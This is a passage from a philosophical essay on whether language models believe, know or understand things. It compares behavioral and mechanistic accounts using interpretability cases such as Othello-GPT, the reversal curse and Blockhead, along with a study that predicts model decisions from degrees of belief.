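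Friedman and Duede's own objection is that probes are too crude to identify mental states. Believing something differs from accepting it for a purpose. A builder may accept the highest price estimate when she draws up a budget without believing the price will be that high. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across situations, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that classifies a model's activations as "true" can't establish whether the model believes the claim or only accepts it. To find out, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

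Friedman and Duede make a similar objection to Williams's work on intentions. Williams asked whether the internal states behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes count as intentions, and found that they direct the output and can concern words that come later. But a rhyme word that the model doesn't choose still influences the line, whereas an intention should settle the choice. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind while carrying out plan A, and that it affects how they do so. Looking at the states in isolation doesn't show whether Haiku is doing the same.

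Neuroscience offers a positive model. Weakly electric fish change the electric fields they produce when they meet, so that the fields don't interfere. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to a fish's whole body. Others watched the fish hunt and found that whole-body signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small area. When researchers applied small-area signals too, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The example supports studying behavior before looking inside, and also shows how much looking inside added.

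Friedman and Duede concede that, on their approach, good behavior in one context does not guarantee good behavior in another, and they consider this a healthy form of caution. But a well-tested mechanism could help to show whether good behavior will carry over, so their argument is better read as a demand for both behavioral and mechanistic evidence than as a case against looking inside the network.

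Behavior alone can go further than they suggest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict what a model will do. They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher. For each of 500 cases per domain, they put 16 different questions to a model. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They modeled the chance that the model takes an action, given its degree of belief z and the threshold τ at which the instructions make the action worthwhile, as

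logit P(action) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

α and β are the same however the decision is posed. Suppose missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, so that τ is 1/3. If z = 0.6 for a patient, and we invent the values α = 0 and β = 3, the model would order the test about 96% of the time. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, and they remained accurate for question types and subjects that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

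This is close to a direct test of interpretationism, and the strongest models pass it in these three domains. The result also weakens Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability, at least for such models. But it doesn't show whether z corresponds to anything inside them. A model that answered every question by estimating what a typical expert would think would fit the formula just as well, and so would a table of consistent answers.

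### The accounts applied to the cases

The table applies the three accounts to networks from the earlier cases and to two imaginary systems. The verdicts are what each account seems to imply, not what its defenders have written.

| Claim | Finding inside | Interpretationist | Dispositionalist | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fisher vector classifier recognizes horses | It often relied on a source tag | No, since it calls a tagged car a horse | In part | Only where it responded to the animal |
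| Othello-GPT knows where the discs are | A board that its predictions depend on | Yes, judging by its moves | Yes, for ordinary games | Yes |
| The random-walk taxi network knows the streets | A good map and a weak signal for its position | Yes, if "knows the streets but loses its place" predicts its errors best | In between | Yes |
| Llama3-8B can add | Many overlapping rules | Yes, for small numbers | In between | Depends on whether the rules share a plan |
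| GPT-3 knows who directed "A Journey Through Time" | Probably an association from the name to the film only | Unclear, since a rational believer could answer both ways around | In between | It stores the fact, but in a form that hardly works as a belief |
| The Sokoban agent plans | Paths that it extends, compares and follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An imaginary network that has memorized all 12,769 sums can add modulo 113 | A complete table | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
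| Blockhead understands conversation | A table of replies | Yes | Yes, if only behavior counts | No |

The accounts rarely contradict one another outright about the real networks. When a mechanism counts against a claim, as in the horse classifier, some behavior does too, and behavior mostly supports the claims that mechanisms support. The accounts disagree about the two imaginary systems, which behave perfectly.

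The reversal curse is also a problem for the interpretationist because she explains behavior by assuming that the system is roughly rational, and a rational agent who believes that Daphne Barrington directed a film can usually say who directed it. The dispositionalist has less trouble, since she can just list which questions the model answers. But her account is less informative, because it doesn't explain why the model can answer some questions and not others, which requires knowing the mechanism.

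### Two systems that behave alike

If one network has memorized every sum modulo 113 and another, equally accurate and confident, uses a general method, an interpretationist who says the second can add has to say the same of the first. This seems acceptable for such a small task. It is harder to accept that Blockhead understands a conversation about grief, which the same view implies.

Dennett's remark about patterns doesn't help her. A description of Blockhead as if it were Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and moods, is far shorter than a list of its replies, so the pattern in its behavior is as real as the pattern in Aunt Bertha's. Requiring the system itself to be compact would concede Block's point, as Block replied when Dennett proposed something similar. To keep her view, she has to accept that Blockhead understands and, like McDermott, distrust our intuitions about it.

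A better reply is that the two networks probably don't behave alike once we count enough behavior. If we trained both on addition modulo 114, the one with a general method might learn faster. If we deleted a few parameters, the one that uses a table might lose particular sums, while the other might become slightly less confident about many. Learning is reasonable to include, because we expect someone who understands addition to learn related tasks easily. But a network doesn't respond to damage to its parameters in the way it responds to a question. An interpretationist who counts the effects of every possible intervention as behavior is counting the mechanism as behavior too. The two networks could then never behave alike, but she would have given up the claim that only behavior matters.

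### How different a mechanism may be

The internal realist has the opposite problem, because she must say which mechanisms are good enough. If she requires one like ours, she has to deny that Block's Martians have beliefs. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), researchers who have looked for cognition in bees, octopuses, plants and slime moulds think very different structures can support cognition if they are arranged in the right way. Cappelen and Dever likewise argue that language models needn't share every human capacity, since people's capacities also differ.

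If she requires too little, almost anything qualifies. Yetman cites a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey that machine learning researchers call any state between a network's input and output a representation. That usage makes the claim that a network has representations trivial. Beckmann and Queloz's "motley mix" of mechanisms makes it hard to choose a standard between too little and too much, since a single model can have some mechanisms that meet the standard and others that don't. They think this mix sets language models apart from people, but people also combine memory with method.

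The realist therefore needs a principle for deciding which differences matter. The most plausible proposals refer back to behavior. Yetman asks whether a state enables behavior that holds up when conditions change. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether a mechanism connects cases that would otherwise remain separate, which shows in how the system handles new cases. If the right mechanism is the one that makes a system flexible and reliable, an interpretationist can agree that it is worth looking for. Fodor's requirement depends less on behavior because it concerns how internal states interact, but he took the pattern of interaction from our ordinary explanations of what people do.

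A low-level description defeats an attribution only if it leads to a rival explanation of the same behavior. "It detects a source tag" competes with "it recognizes horses" because both explain why the classifier answered "horse" and they predict different answers for other pictures. Describing a brain as cells that exchange signals doesn't compete in this way with saying that the person believes it will rain. Cappelen and Dever object to arguments that a language model is "just" a program that multiplies matrices or predicts words. Such arguments have the same flaw as arguing that people have no beliefs because their brains are made of neurons.

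If neuroscientists found that people add 36 and 59 the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does, by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit, we would still say that people can add, since they can also check the sum on paper and notice mistakes. But if we found a stored table of replies in a friend's head, a representationalist would say that we had been wrong about our friend, and an interpretationist would say that we had learned something astonishing about how our friend's beliefs work. No head could hold such a table, so we have little reason to trust either reaction.

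Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people explained one another by beliefs and desires very successfully before anyone could look into a living brain. The realist can answer that those people were relying on a safe assumption, that others work roughly as they do themselves. Psychological tests rely on it too. Millière and Buckner argue that a test of whether someone recognizes false beliefs is informative about people partly because of what we assume about the mechanisms behind their answers. We can't make the same assumption about a language model, so we learn less from the same score. This explains why mechanisms seem to matter more for networks than for people. An interpretationist can accept this, because the assumption lets us generalize from a few answers to many.

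### Mechanism as evidence about untested behavior

The middle answer is that a mechanism can defeat an attribution by showing what the system would do in situations that nobody has tested. Here is a simple case with invented numbers. A model has solved 20 problems of some type, and we consider it equally likely that it uses a general method and that it has stored solutions. A general method would solve 95% of new problems, and stored solutions would help with 20%. If both explanations predict the 20 successes equally well, we should expect the model to solve the next new problem with a probability of

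0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.575

Now researchers look inside and find evidence that is nine times as likely if the model has stored solutions. The probability of a general method falls to 10%, and the expected success rate falls to

0.1 · 0.95 + 0.9 · 0.20 = 0.275

The 20 successes haven't changed, but they no longer support the claim that the model can solve such problems. In Pollock's terms, the finding undercuts that claim. If the model then fails on new problems, those failures rebut the claim.

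This answer fits most of the cases, including the side markers on X-rays and the taxi network's weak position signal. It also addresses Friedman and Duede's concern, because a finding that predicts new behavior can be checked against that behavior. And it explains why behavior is sometimes enough. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions without looking inside it because its answers in one setting were a good guide to its answers in another. Looking inside is more useful for situations that are rare or that nobody has thought of, like a photograph with a source tag in the corner.

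A mechanism can still defeat some attributions of competence, depending on what they mean. "Can add modulo 113" describes what a system can do, and a complete table can do it. "Worked out the sum" describes how the system got the answer, so a network that has both a stored table and a general method did not work out a sum if it took the answer from the table, even if it would have given the same answer without the table. The same holds for planning as Bush's team defines it, since the agent must form and evaluate plans internally. For such claims, finding the wrong mechanism is direct evidence that the claim is false, and an interpretationist can agree because the claim was about the process.

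It is harder to tell whether "knows", "believes" and "understands" describe only behavior or also how it is produced. We use these words to predict what people will do, as the interpretationist says, but we also withdraw them when we learn that a student copied every answer, often because we expect the student to fail the next exam. If we would still withdraw them from a student who could go on copying undetected forever, then they partly describe how someone arrives at an answer, and a mechanism could show that they don't apply to a system that never makes a mistake.
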